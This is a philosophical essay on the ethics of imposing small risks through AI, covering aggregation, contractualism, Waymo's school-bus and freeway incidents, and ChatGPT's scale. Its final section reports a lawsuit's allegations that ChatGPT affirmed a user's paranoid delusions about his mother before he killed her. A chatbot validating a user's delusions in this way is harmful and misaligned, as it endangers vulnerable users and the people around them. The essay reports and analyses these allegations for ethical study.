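# Imposing small risks of severe harm on others through AI: consent, aggregation and individual risk

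## What it means to impose a risk on someone

To impose a risk on someone is to act in a way that raises that person's chance of suffering harm, whether or not the harm occurs. People do this all day without thinking about it, for example when they drive near pedestrians or fry chips below a neighbour's flat. The ethics of risk is the study of when such conduct is morally permissible. The field is fairly young. Placani and Broadhead (2024) explain in *Risk and Responsibility in Context* that moral theories traditionally assumed that actions had known outcomes and left uncertainty to decision theory. Artificial intelligence has given the field new cases, because a company that releases an AI system can expose millions of people to a very small chance of death or serious injury, and many of them will have had no say in it.

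People in that position are third parties, who neither develop the system nor choose to use it. For example, a pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car has not chosen the car, unlike its passenger. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) concedes that a person at risk is usually also one of the causes of the danger, if only by being where she is. He still holds that one party imposes the risk on the other, because the pedestrian is often fully entitled to be there and someone else's act brings the danger.

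Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over everyone exposed. In an example from the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, an action with a 1 in 10 chance of killing a person is five times worse by this measure than one with a 1 in 50 chance. Individual risk is the chance that a given person suffers harm over a stated period, such as a year. Societal risk is the chance of an accident that harms at least a stated number of people. A tail risk is a very improbable outcome that would be far worse than the ordinary ones. Expected harm alone can obscure a tail risk, because one near-certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both amount to about one expected death.

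### The puzzle of prohibition and permission

Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition* starts from two cases. In the first, A puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the head of B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and B never finds out. A has still done something seriously wrong. No amount of fun would justify it, a bystander could rightly have used force to stop it, and A would deserve punishment. In the second case, A makes toast. There is some chance, on the order of one in billions, that the toaster starts a fire that kills B, who lives next door, but nobody thinks B has a say in whether A makes toast.

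A blanket ban on exposing others to any chance of death without their consent fails on the second case, because it would forbid making toast, along with driving, cooking with gas and most of what people do near one another. Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, begins from a weaker version, a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something defeats it. That is more believable, but the whole difficulty is then deciding what defeats the right.

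The obvious repair, a threshold that permits smaller chances of harm and forbids larger ones, can permit an act that is more likely to hurt somebody than one it forbids. Smith shows this with a case from the philosopher David McCarthy. A has a toxic chemical to get rid of. He can tip it into a pond he shares with B, which gives B a one-in-a-thousand chance of harmful exposure, or into a river with a million people living downstream, each of whom then has a one-in-a-million chance. A threshold between those two chances forbids using the pond and permits using the river, although using the river is far more likely to hurt somebody.

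The arithmetic is short. If each person has a chance p of dying, each has a chance 1 − p of surviving. When the risks are independent, so that one person's fate has no bearing on another's, the chance that all n people survive is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one death is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person's risk of death (p) is one in a million and the number of people exposed (n) is one million, the chance of at least one death is about 63 per cent (Smith gives sixty-four). The expected harm, n × p, is one death. This is compatible with the 63 per cent figure because the number of deaths can vary. The chance of no deaths is roughly 37 per cent, of exactly one 37 per cent, and of two or more 26 per cent. With five million people, the chance of at least one death passes 99 per cent, though each individual's risk is unchanged. The formula also works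 for one person over time. Someone who runs a one-in-a-million risk of death every day for eighty years has nearly a 3 per cent chance of dying from it. So a rule that always permits small risks ends up permitting almost certain deaths.

Thresholds have another problem, which doesn't depend on how many people are at risk. Suppose A plays roulette on B again, but first picks his revolver at random from a hundred thousand, only one of which has a bullet in it. Each revolver has six chambers, so B's risk is one in 600,000. If the threshold is one in 500,000, A does nothing wrong by this standard, and by adding more revolvers he could bring the risk below that of making toast. Hardly anyone will accept this. It doesn't help much to reply that the roulette player intends the risk and the cook doesn't. Smith imagines that A's toaster is broken and that someone offers him toast if he will play a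 round on B. A now wants only toast, but playing the round is hardly any better than before.

Smith answers that "risk" has two meanings, probability and normalcy. Normalcy concerns how much explanation a bad outcome would need. If B dies at the hands of a roulette player, nothing needs explaining, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and this one was as ordinary a place as any. If B dies because of A's toast, people will ask how it happened, and the answer will involve bad wiring or a gas leak. In the sense of normalcy, the roulette player imposes the highest possible risk however many revolvers he starts with. In the river case, if it would be quite normal for someone downstream to fall ill, then there must be a particular person for whom it would be quite normal, and if all are equally placed, this is true of everyone. A therefore can't lower the risk to each person, in this sense,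 by spreading it over more people.

This fits the intuitions well, and Smith offers it to supplement probability, not replace it. Its weak point is that it is hard to apply. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random from the likely ones, so a rare dangerous answer somewhat resembles both the bullet in the hundred-thousandth revolver and the faulty toaster, and it is unclear which comparison to trust. Smith notes that any ethics of risk has to deal with the same cases, so people who distrust talk of rights or normalcy still face the puzzle.

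### Whose probability?

The revolver examples include the odds, but outside such examples it matters what a probability is. On one view, it measures how strongly the available evidence supports an outcome. On another, it is an objective chance, a feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Writers on risk usually take this chance to be a frequency, such as the number of deaths per million people of a certain kind.

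Evidential and objective risk can differ, as an example from Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021) shows. Beth means to kill Adam, who is sitting on a park bench. She loads what she reasonably takes to be one live round into a six-shooter, spins the cylinder and fires. The round is a blank. On her evidence, Adam has a one-in-six chance of dying, but the objective chance is zero. Beth still acts wrongly, which suggests that whether someone may act depends on their evidence. Smith also prefers the evidential reading.

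Using frequencies to estimate a person's risk raises the problem of the reference class. A pedestrian belongs to many groups, such as people over seventy, people who cross at night and people in dark coats. Each group has its own accident rate, and no established rule determines which rate is hers. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that regulators who set rules by frequentist risk have no normative basis for doing so. That seems too severe if a frequency is treated as evidence about a person, but it is a fair warning against treating it as a fact about her. Risk estimates are also seldom firm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only clear cases of known probability involve things like fair dice and coins, and nearly every real decision is made "under uncertainty". A new AI system has no long record from which to calculate a frequency, so estimates of its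 risk have to rely on tests and judgement.

### Is a risk that comes to nothing a harm?

Philosophers call a risk pure when the harm never occurs and the person exposed never learns of the danger. In the roulette case, nearly everyone agrees that the sleeper was wronged, but philosophers have long disputed whether she was also harmed. The answer affects some practical questions. Bowen (2022) points out in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* that many people think the state may restrict liberty only to prevent harm, and that defensive force must be proportionate to the harm it averts. The answer also affects compensation, since courts generally award it for losses, and Rowe observes that far more conduct would call for it if risks were harms in themselves.

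According to Rowe, the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein holds that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and that anyone who imposes such a risk damages that interest and leaves them worse off. Bowen replies that people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury, and that frustrating a desire that derives from another in this way does not make a life go worse. He gives the example of a man who wants snow in the mountains so that he can ski, but who gets no benefit from the snow because he doesn't go. The reply is strong, although Zhou has since defended the desire-based account in *Undesirably risky affairs*, while granting that most writers reject it.

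John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, appeals to autonomy instead. Somebody who lays a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even from people who never go near it, and Oberdiek thinks that risk in general removes options in this way. But this does not explain the worst cases. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, asks about a gunman who fires at a patient in a coma and misses. The patient had no options to lose, yet the shot was just as terrible. Placani's own view is that the gunman damages the victim's dignity by making her a target, and that this is both a wrong and a harm. This is persuasive about gunmen, but her argument concerns people who impose risks in order to do harm, and she leaves open which careless or reckless risks damage dignity too. The risks a company imposes by releasing a flawed product are usually among those she leaves open.

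The best argument on the other side comes from Stephen Perry, and Steigleder sets it out with an example close to Perry's own. Suppose that a certain dose of a toxin in workplace air gives a quarter of the men exposed a severe lung disease. Those men have bodily traits that make them susceptible, and a doctor with enough knowledge could identify them. The 25 per cent figure therefore describes the group and the limits of what anyone knows about it, not a risk inflicted on each worker, and it makes no difference to the life of a worker who was never going to fall ill. Perry nevertheless thinks that imposing a risk can wrong people and infringe their rights.

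Rowe argues that a risk is not itself a harm, using the example of a machine that tumbles twenty numbered balls and fires a gun at Adam if number 13 comes out. A perfect predictor knows that number 13 will not come out. A guardian who cared only about Adam's interests and knew of this prediction would pay nothing to have the machine switched off. If the risk were itself a harm, the guardian would have reason to pay something to remove it.

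Stefánsson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies to Rowe's example by taking objective probability to be the best judgement that anyone could possibly make with all the relevant facts. If perfect prediction is possible, the chance of ball 13 was zero from the start and Adam faced no risk, so the example proves nothing. If it is not possible, the risk was real, and a sensible guardian might well give something up to remove it. On this view, a woman with an undetected heart condition that never troubles her was still worse off for having it. The reply works against Rowe's example, but it also implies that if perfect prediction is possible, every chance is zero or one, and hardly any pure risks are left to be harms.

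We can judge when people may impose risks without settling whether a pure risk is itself a harm. Bowen argues that even if some pure risks are harms, they are too few to explain why imposing risk matters morally, since it matters just as much in cases that the proposed accounts of harm leave out. Rowe also accepts that a risk can be wrongful without being a harm, though he thinks it is then a lesser wrong.

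### Consent, and the point of view from which to judge

Consent matters to whether imposing a risk is wrong, because someone who freely accepts a risk and understands it has much less to complain of. But third parties are by definition people the system's makers did not sign up, and a driver has no practical way to ask everybody she might hit. If each of them had to agree first, any one of them could veto the activity, which would amount to a blanket ban on imposing risk.

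The usual substitute for actual consent is hypothetical consent, the agreement people would have reason to give if asked. It is not the same as consent, because no one has actually agreed, and it is only as good as the account of what people have reason to accept. Much also depends on whether people are imagined to judge ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will suffer the harm, or ex post, by the harms people will in fact suffer, even if no one yet knows who they are.

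Cases of mass vaccination, which are central to Frick's influential discussion in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), illustrate the difference. In a simplified version, a grave disease threatens a million children, and either of two vaccines would stop it. The first gives every child an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. The second will certainly kill one girl, whom the doctors can name but for some reason cannot exempt, and is harmless to all the other children.

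The expected harm from each vaccine is one death. If only deaths count, the two are therefore equal under aggregation, which means adding up harms or benefits to different people so that many small ones can outweigh one large one. Ex ante, they are very different. Every parent has good reason to accept the first vaccine, because it trades a grave danger for a minute one, while the parents of the named girl have every reason to refuse the second. The difference is smaller ex post, because the first vaccine will probably kill a child too, and that death will be just as great a loss even though nobody could name the child beforehand. That child is a statistical victim, someone who will predictably suffer harm but whom nobody can yet identify, while the named girl is an identified victim.

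Contractualists disagree about which of these two standpoints to take. They hold that an act is wrong if some affected individual could reasonably reject the principle permitting it, and they compare individual people's complaints, each measured by how much the act burdens that person. Ex ante contractualists give a complaint less weight the less likely the harm is, and ex post contractualists do not. Suikkanen argues in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that the ex ante view gives moral weight to information about identity that ought to be irrelevant, and that the ex post view gives the wrong answer about socially useful risks.

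A small change to the example illustrates the first complaint. Suppose the first vaccine kills only children with a rare gene, and no test for the gene exists. On the evidence, each child's risk is one in a million. Then a laboratory develops a test and finds a single carrier. The vaccine and the children are the same as before, but the case has become the other one, because we now know which child the vaccine would kill. This matters because some ex ante views measure people's prospects by epistemic probabilities, which depend on what is known. *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them* (Ossenkopp, 2026) sets out one such view in order to criticise it. Defenders can say that new knowledge should change what anyone could justify to that child, but these views still create an uncomfortable incentive to avoid running the test.

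Adding everything up would avoid that incentive, but it would also let enough trivial benefits outweigh a death. Limited aggregation is meant to prevent this while still allowing some adding up, by counting only claims that are serious enough relative to the largest competing claim. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that there is any stable middle ground. She argues that many of the proposed alternatives are themselves forms of aggregation, and that the rest, if applied to the ordinary risky conduct behind nearly all accidental harm, "would rule out all action". If she is right, anyone who wants to permit driving must accept some adding up.

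### When one decision goes to everyone

In most of these examples, one person takes a single chance. Millions of people make toast, and toaster fires will predictably kill someone eventually, but each cook contributes only a tiny part of the total risk. With software, one company can be responsible for the total. When its engineers decide how much room a driverless car should leave when passing a cyclist, every car in the fleet gets the same setting. The engineers impose a million tiny risks at once, and a death somewhere may be a foreseeable result of that single decision.

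It then matters which act we are judging because, as Smith remarks, the risk an action carries can depend on how much its description includes. Here the difference is enormous. One car passing one cyclist is about as dangerous as making toast, but the decision to release the setting to the whole fleet is much more like tipping the chemical into the river. Both descriptions are true, and a company will naturally prefer the one that makes the risk look smaller.

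Copying also undermines the assumption that risks are independent. Suppose a million people each still face a one-in-a-million risk of death, but the danger is now a single flaw in software they all depend on, so that either everyone dies or no one does. Their risks are now correlated. Each person's individual risk is unchanged, and the expected harm is still one death. But the chance that anybody dies has dropped from about 63 per cent to one in a million, while the chance that all million die has risen from almost zero to one in a million. This difference appears in societal risk but not in individual risk or expected harm.

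Most real systems will fall somewhere in between, since copies of the same program run in different streets and answer different people. Copying also has benefits, because a repair to shared software can reach the whole fleet overnight, whereas a human driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving. A company can also pool the records from all its copies to estimate the danger better than any one driver could. But each substantial update makes those records a little less reliable as a guide, because they describe the old version's behaviour.

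## Driverless cars: a lower average risk and different victims

Driverless taxis are a good first case because Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes detailed figures on its crashes. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271 million miles in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

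If we take these figures at face value, driverless cars make streets much safer, even for people who never asked for them. But the average risk can fall while some people face a higher risk or begin to face a danger that human drivers seldom pose, so contractualists need to know more than the average.

### How good the safety record is

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash reports and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where its taxis operate. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in the dense parts of a city. Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, whereas the police never hear of about 32 per cent of injury crashes between human drivers.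 Waymo raises the human injury rate to make up for this. The correction is a national estimate and may not suit each city, but without it the reduction would still be about three-quarters.

Waymo counts every crash that one of its cars was in, whoever caused it, so the figures are a poor measure of blame. In *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), the Los Angeles Times found that 82 of the 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County so far that year happened while the Waymo was standing still. The improvement varies with the type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96 per cent, but front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent and now make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. The count leaves out crashes that a Waymo provokes without touching anything, because police data also leave out vehicles that made no contact.

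Insurance claims come somewhat closer to measuring responsibility. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, covered 25 million miles and found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety features, the reduction was 90 per cent. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions outside analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that support the company's claim. The head of research at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, has praised Waymo for publishing its data, though this doesn't confirm the result.

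Deaths are still too few to compare Waymo with human drivers. American roads see a little more than one death per hundred million miles, which would mean roughly three over the distance Waymo has driven, and chance alone could easily turn three into none or six. The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes involving Waymos, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and the Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of them. The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but a system could be very good at avoiding ordinary crashes and still have rare failures that kill.

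The comparison is also with the average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo has no reliable way to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The cities in the data get hardly any snow, and the data exclude freeways. Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that the vehicles are probably "quite safer than human drivers for most driving conditions", but only in the places where they may operate today. That conclusion seems right, and it still strongly favours Waymo.

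### Stopped buses and closed lanes

Every US state requires traffic to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is out, because children may be crossing. In 2025, schools in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, began reporting that Waymo robotaxis were driving past stopped buses. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports twenty cases in Austin by 1 December and six in Atlanta. Nobody was hurt, but in one Austin case a student was still in the road, according to the school district's letter to Waymo.

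The cars typically slowed or stopped and then set off again too early. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company as explaining that the software includes features that keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After stopping for a bus, a car could calculate that it was holding the bus up and drive on to clear the way. People who pass a stopped bus are usually in a hurry or haven't noticed it, but these cars were following a rule that makes sense on most streets, and every car with the same software was liable to make the same mistake.

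None of this appears in the injury figures, which don't count a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone. Even if the fault had caused injuries, the figures might have changed little. They pool every software version Waymo has ever run, across a total of 271 million miles, whereas the recall covers only the eleven weeks of software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November.

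Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called an early incident of this sort an "edge case". That is fair from the company's position, since stopped school buses are a tiny part of what its cars encounter, but a child who takes the bus is in this situation twice every school day.

Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall in December. Austin's twentieth case came after the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had found happened after Waymo reported the repair complete. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also includes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March 2026. If both statements are true, the problem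 continued for some months after the supposed repair but may since have stopped.

Human drivers pass stopped buses too, so twenty-six violations don't show that children were in more danger than before. Showing that would require knowing how often each kind of driver passes a stopped bus when it meets one, which a count of citations doesn't provide. Waymo claimed after the update that its cars were now better than people at this, but the federal inquiry is a good reason not to rely on that claim yet.

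The child whom a Waymo hit near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 faced a more familiar danger. *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), from the Albanian news site Albeu, reports that the child came out from behind a parked car, that the taxi slowed sharply before the collision, and that the injuries were minor. NHTSA is investigating this case separately. Any driver might have faced the same situation, and a machine may well brake sooner than a person would. The average risk already includes accidents like this one, and they don't seem to involve a new kind of risk.

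Road workers have more in common with the children at the bus stop. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymos had driven into a closed construction area near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing the traffic, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Again nobody was hurt. But the company had already paused freeway rides in May over similar errors, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). It has now suspended these rides in all its American markets. The 82 per cent reduction excludes freeway miles, so it is not evidence that people who repair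 freeways are safer. Three cars entering the same closure is also what one would expect of a correlated risk.

### Comparing each person's prospects

Ex ante contractualism is the form of contractualism most favourable to a company like Waymo. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, defends it, as does Frick. It compares each affected person's prospects under different principles, such as one that permits driverless taxis, one that forbids them and one that permits them under conditions. These prospects depend on both the size of a possible harm and its probability. Anyone whose prospects are worse under one principle than under another has a complaint against the first, and the complaint is as large as the difference.

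In symbols, let p be one person's chance of a certain harm without the taxis, q the same person's chance with them, H the size of the harm and B whatever else that person gains from the taxis. The change in that person's prospects is

B − (q − p) × H

If permitting driverless taxis gives no one an expected net loss, then no one has a complaint against permitting them that a ban would answer. This conclusion doesn't require adding one person's gains to another's, because each person's expected gains are weighed only against their own expected losses.

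When some people lose, contractualists compare the strongest individual complaint on each side. T. M. Scanlon, who developed the theory, holds that a person cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening her if every alternative would burden someone else much more. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) illustrates this with a choice between killing one man and leaving ten million people in slight discomfort. Contractualists hold that killing him is wrong because none of the ten million has a complaint nearly as strong as his, and their complaints can't be added together.

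In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, everyone has a 20-in-100,000 chance each year of being seriously injured by a car. Driverless taxis cut this to 4 in 100,000 for most people but raise it to 30 in 100,000 for the thousand children who take a school bus. The average risk falls, and expected serious injuries drop from twenty a year to about four. Anyone who adds up costs and benefits will favour the taxis, although each of those children is now 50% more likely to be seriously injured.

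Under ex ante contractualism, the children can't reasonably insist on a ban if the only alternative is to keep the taxis as they are. A ban would raise each adult's annual risk by 16 in 100,000, whereas keeping the taxis raises each child's by 10 in 100,000, so each adult has the larger complaint. But suppose the town could keep the taxis and make them stop properly for buses, with slightly longer journeys as a result. The adults would keep nearly all their gains, and the children would no longer face the extra risk. An adult's complaint about a few minutes' delay is much weaker than a child's complaint about the danger, so the children can reject a principle that lets the fault continue. The conclusion therefore depends on which alternatives are available, and a company that compares its cars only with human drivers leaves out the option of fixing the fault, which matters most to these children.

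James adds that a risk too small for one driver to take into account on a trip to the shops may still matter to a regulator, who can see the pattern over thousands of trips and adjust the rules. A company with a fleet can see the pattern too. NHTSA reasoned similarly when it learned of the first school bus incident. Waymo's cars were covering two million miles a week, so it concluded there had very probably been others.

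### Justifying each step

Judging a practice by everyone's prospects at the outset has a well-known difficulty. Suppose a country chooses a few people by lottery each year, forces them into lethal medical experiments, and uses the results to save many more lives than the experiments take. Before the draw, everyone has a better chance of a long life with the lottery than without it, so ex ante contractualists seem bound to approve of it. James denies this. He thinks the odds are irrelevant in such a case, and that the issue is how much a person's claim to control her own body weighs against the possibility of saving lives.

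Frick's solution is a decomposition test. A practice passes if each of its steps is justifiable to every person at the time someone carries it out, given what people know by then. Holding the draw might pass. Forcing the chosen woman onto the operating table does not, because by then she has everything to lose, and her excellent odds before the draw do not justify the operation to her. Mass vaccination with a slightly risky vaccine passes at every step, because the injection is still a good bet for each child when the nurse gives it.

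The test is useful for judging Waymo because the company's knowledge changed. When it released the faulty software in August 2025, it may have had good evidence that the cars were safe, and if so the release was justifiable even to the children it endangered. By 20 November the Austin school district had documented nineteen violations. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling, from 5.20 to 9.30 in the morning and 3 to 7 in the afternoon (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). The district says Waymo refused. Continuing to operate at those hours was a new decision, which Waymo had to justify given the nineteen violations and a repair that nobody outside the company had checked.

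Waymo could have replied that keeping its taxis off the road might have made the children less safe, because human drivers would have made some of the same journeys and, by the company's figures, they injure far more pedestrians. This is a serious reply to the district's request, but a weaker one to the more modest request that the cars avoid streets where buses were stopping, or wait behind every stopped bus until somebody had confirmed the repair.

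The decomposition test is harder to apply within a single journey. Suppose that a car's software never swerves into another lane to avoid a collision, because swerving generally hurts more people than it saves. This rule improves everyone's prospects when engineers install it, but in the last second before a crash it is terrible for the cyclist in front. If that second counts as a separate step, hardly any general driving rule could pass the test. If it doesn't count, because nobody decides anything in that second, a company could get many schemes past the test just by automating their later steps, even though the cruel lottery would still be unacceptable if a machine took the losers away.

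The best test of responsibility is probably whether anyone could still have intervened. Nobody can review a rule in the second before a collision, but during the weeks when reports kept arriving from Austin, people at Waymo could have changed what the cars did, and they remained answerable for choosing not to.

### The rider, the pedestrian and the child

In mass vaccination, the children who bear the risk are also the ones who benefit, so the programme divides into a million separate gambles, each in one child's interest. Frick calls a case competitive at the ex ante stage when people's interests conflict from the start. In the simplest version, one group gets all the benefits and another gets only the risk. Endörfer notes that such a case does not divide into gambles that are good for each person who takes them.

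His main example is air travel. Parts occasionally fall off aeroplanes and injure people below, among them an Amish farmer named Jeb, who never flies. Jeb's lifetime risk of such an injury is one in a million, and ten million people are in his position. Ex ante contractualists permit flying because a remote chance of injury is a much smaller burden than the certainty of having to do without air travel. So a competitive case does not have to end in a ban. But Jeb still has a real complaint, which defenders of flying can only outweigh, since they can't tell him that he benefits from it.

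Comparing a driverless taxi's riders to the passengers and everybody else to Jeb is mostly wrong. The rider is the simple case, since she has chosen the car, gets the journey and can take a different taxi next time, although she has not agreed to everything the car might do. In May 2026, one couple's Waymo drove through a construction zone with police chasing it, and the man told CBS News that he had thought they were going to die.

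A pedestrian who never rides looks like Jeb, but differs from him because the taxis may make his own walks safer. Waymo reports seven crashes with injured pedestrians, where its benchmark would lead one to expect about 93. Whether he gains depends on how many of the taxis' journeys replace human driving. Each Waymo mile carries about 7 per cent of the danger that a human-driven mile poses to pedestrians. If a share s of the taxis' miles replaces human miles, each Waymo mile changes the danger to pedestrians by

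0.07 − s

measured against the danger of one human-driven mile. Pedestrians are safer overall as soon as more than 7 per cent of the taxis' miles are miles that a person would otherwise have driven. Waymo makes a similar argument about injury crashes in general but states it wrongly. It says that the taxis could only cause a net increase if they raised the total distance people travel by car by over 80 per cent. What its figures imply is that more than about 80 per cent of the taxis' own miles would have to be additional ones. This still seems unlikely, given that the service competes with ordinary taxis, although cars that circulate empty between riders do add some miles.

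So the typical pedestrian probably has no complaint on the ex ante view, though nobody asked for his consent. Even if he gains nothing from the journeys, he can still gain from the cars' safer driving. He is better off than Jeb, and better off than he was when people drove all the taxis.

The child at the bus stop is harder to classify. She is a pedestrian too, and on most of her walks she gets the same benefit, but during the few minutes when she crosses in front of her bus, she may be at greater risk than before. Her total risk has probably fallen, but if one counts only those minutes, the case may be competitive, because she bears the risk while the taxi passengers save time.

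This is the problem of the reference class again, and contractualists have no agreed way to solve it. They judge principles from general standpoints, such as that of someone who might suffer an injury, rather than from each real person's circumstances. That leaves open whether the relevant standpoint is that of a resident of Austin or that of a child getting off a bus. A broad description helps the company, because it can then weigh a new danger to the child against all the ordinary accidents its cars avoid.

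In practice, the choice of description matters less than it seems. When deciding whether the taxis may operate at all, it is fair to count all the child's risks, because a ban would remove both the safer streets and the dangerous bus stops. The safer streets are irrelevant to whether Waymo may leave the fault in place, because she would still have them if the cars stopped properly. She can therefore accept driverless taxis and still reject the risk from a defect that the company could repair or avoid. The same reasoning applies to the road worker, who has an even stronger case for keeping the cars away because Waymo has no published freeway record to weigh against the danger.

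Mawakana has said she believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi, provided that companies are open about safety. Ex ante contractualists would set a more demanding standard, wanting acceptance from each person who might be killed. Their critics go further and argue that a large enough fleet will certainly kill somebody, and that nobody should discount that person's death merely because she was unlikely to be the victim.

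### Risks that people impose on each other

The legal scholar George Fletcher observed in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that two motorists expose each other to much the same danger, whereas a pilot endangers a farmer on the ground who poses no comparable danger to the pilot. Fletcher used this contrast to explain when someone who causes an accident should pay for it. As a principle about permissible risk, it would allow people to impose on each other only the kinds of risk that they all impose.

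Reciprocity explains many everyday judgements without any calculation. Neighbours may make toast, for example, because each may impose the same small fire risk on the other. But a strict version of reciprocity would rule out ordinary driving too, because someone who only ever walks has never posed the danger to motorists that they pose to her. To permit driving, defenders of reciprocity have to take a wider view, in which a community shares out risks and benefits over time and most people both impose risks and bear them.

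A company's fleet fits even this wider view badly. A motorist who runs a red light may die in the crash, which gives her a strong reason to be careful. Waymo can lose money, customers and its permits, but it can't be physically injured, and an empty taxi has no occupants at risk. The company also puts everyone in Phoenix at some risk, while a pedestrian there can't impose a similar risk on it. People do tolerate one-sided risks from bus and haulage companies, but those companies' drivers share some of the danger.

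Fletcher was concerned with people who create more danger than the background level that everybody accepts. Waymo's cars seem to create much less than that on city streets, so the fleet meets his standard for the amount of risk. It is less clear whether the fleet creates the same kind of risk as other drivers. If only the type of injury matters, a taxi that passes a stopped bus threatens a child with the same thing as an impatient commuter does. If the cause matters too, the risks are different, because commuters don't pass a bus in order to stop delaying it, and a software release can give thousands of taxis the same fault on the same day.

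The cause does seem to matter, because people protect themselves from drivers by knowing roughly what mistakes drivers make. Parents teach children to make eye contact with a driver before crossing, and road crews put out cones and signs that they expect people to understand. These precautions can't protect against a car that stops for a child and then sets off for reasons no one could guess. This may happen very rarely, and the total danger may still be lower, but the people at risk have lost some of their ability to protect themselves, and injury statistics don't measure that loss.

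Since a fleet can't offer the public real reciprocity, outside control has to partly take its place, and at present there is little of it before vehicles reach the road. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), NHTSA does not approve new vehicle technology in advance. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency investigates when something goes wrong. In California the state decides where robotaxis may operate, and a San Diego councillor complained to the Los Angeles Times that her city "didn't even know when the robotaxis were coming". The freeway ban reverses the usual order by staying in force until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the fault, so the company has to produce its evidence before road workers bear the risk.

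## Chatbots with a billion users: tiny risks that add up

Waymo knows when one of its cars hits somebody, but the developer of a chatbot seldom learns what users do after a conversation. A chatbot may also have far more users than any taxi service has riders. In September 2026, OpenAI said that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week. Almost all of them want something harmless, such as a recipe or help with an essay. But if one user in a hundred million went on to hurt somebody each week, there would be about 12 such cases a week.

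In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The same shares of 1.2 billion users would be 840,000 and 1.8 million, though the shares may have changed because OpenAI has since replaced its models. OpenAI also warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and count. The estimates don't measure harm done by ChatGPT, since any group of a billion people includes many in crisis.

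These users at least chose to open the program. The people who live with them are third parties and may not know about the conversations.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

On 3 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in their home in Old Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. He had been talking to ChatGPT for months. In December, First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft and others in a San Francisco court.

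Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) reports the bank's allegations that ChatGPT accepted Soelberg's paranoid ideas, built on them, and listed more than ten attempts on his life. The bank says that when his mother's printer blinked, ChatGPT told him the printer was a surveillance device and that she knew about it, and that when he claimed she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents, it treated this as part of an assassination plot. The bank blames OpenAI's design decisions, alleging that the company stopped requiring ChatGPT to reject users' false premises, instructed it to keep conversations going when danger arose, and rushed out GPT-4o, the model Soelberg used, over its safety team's objections.

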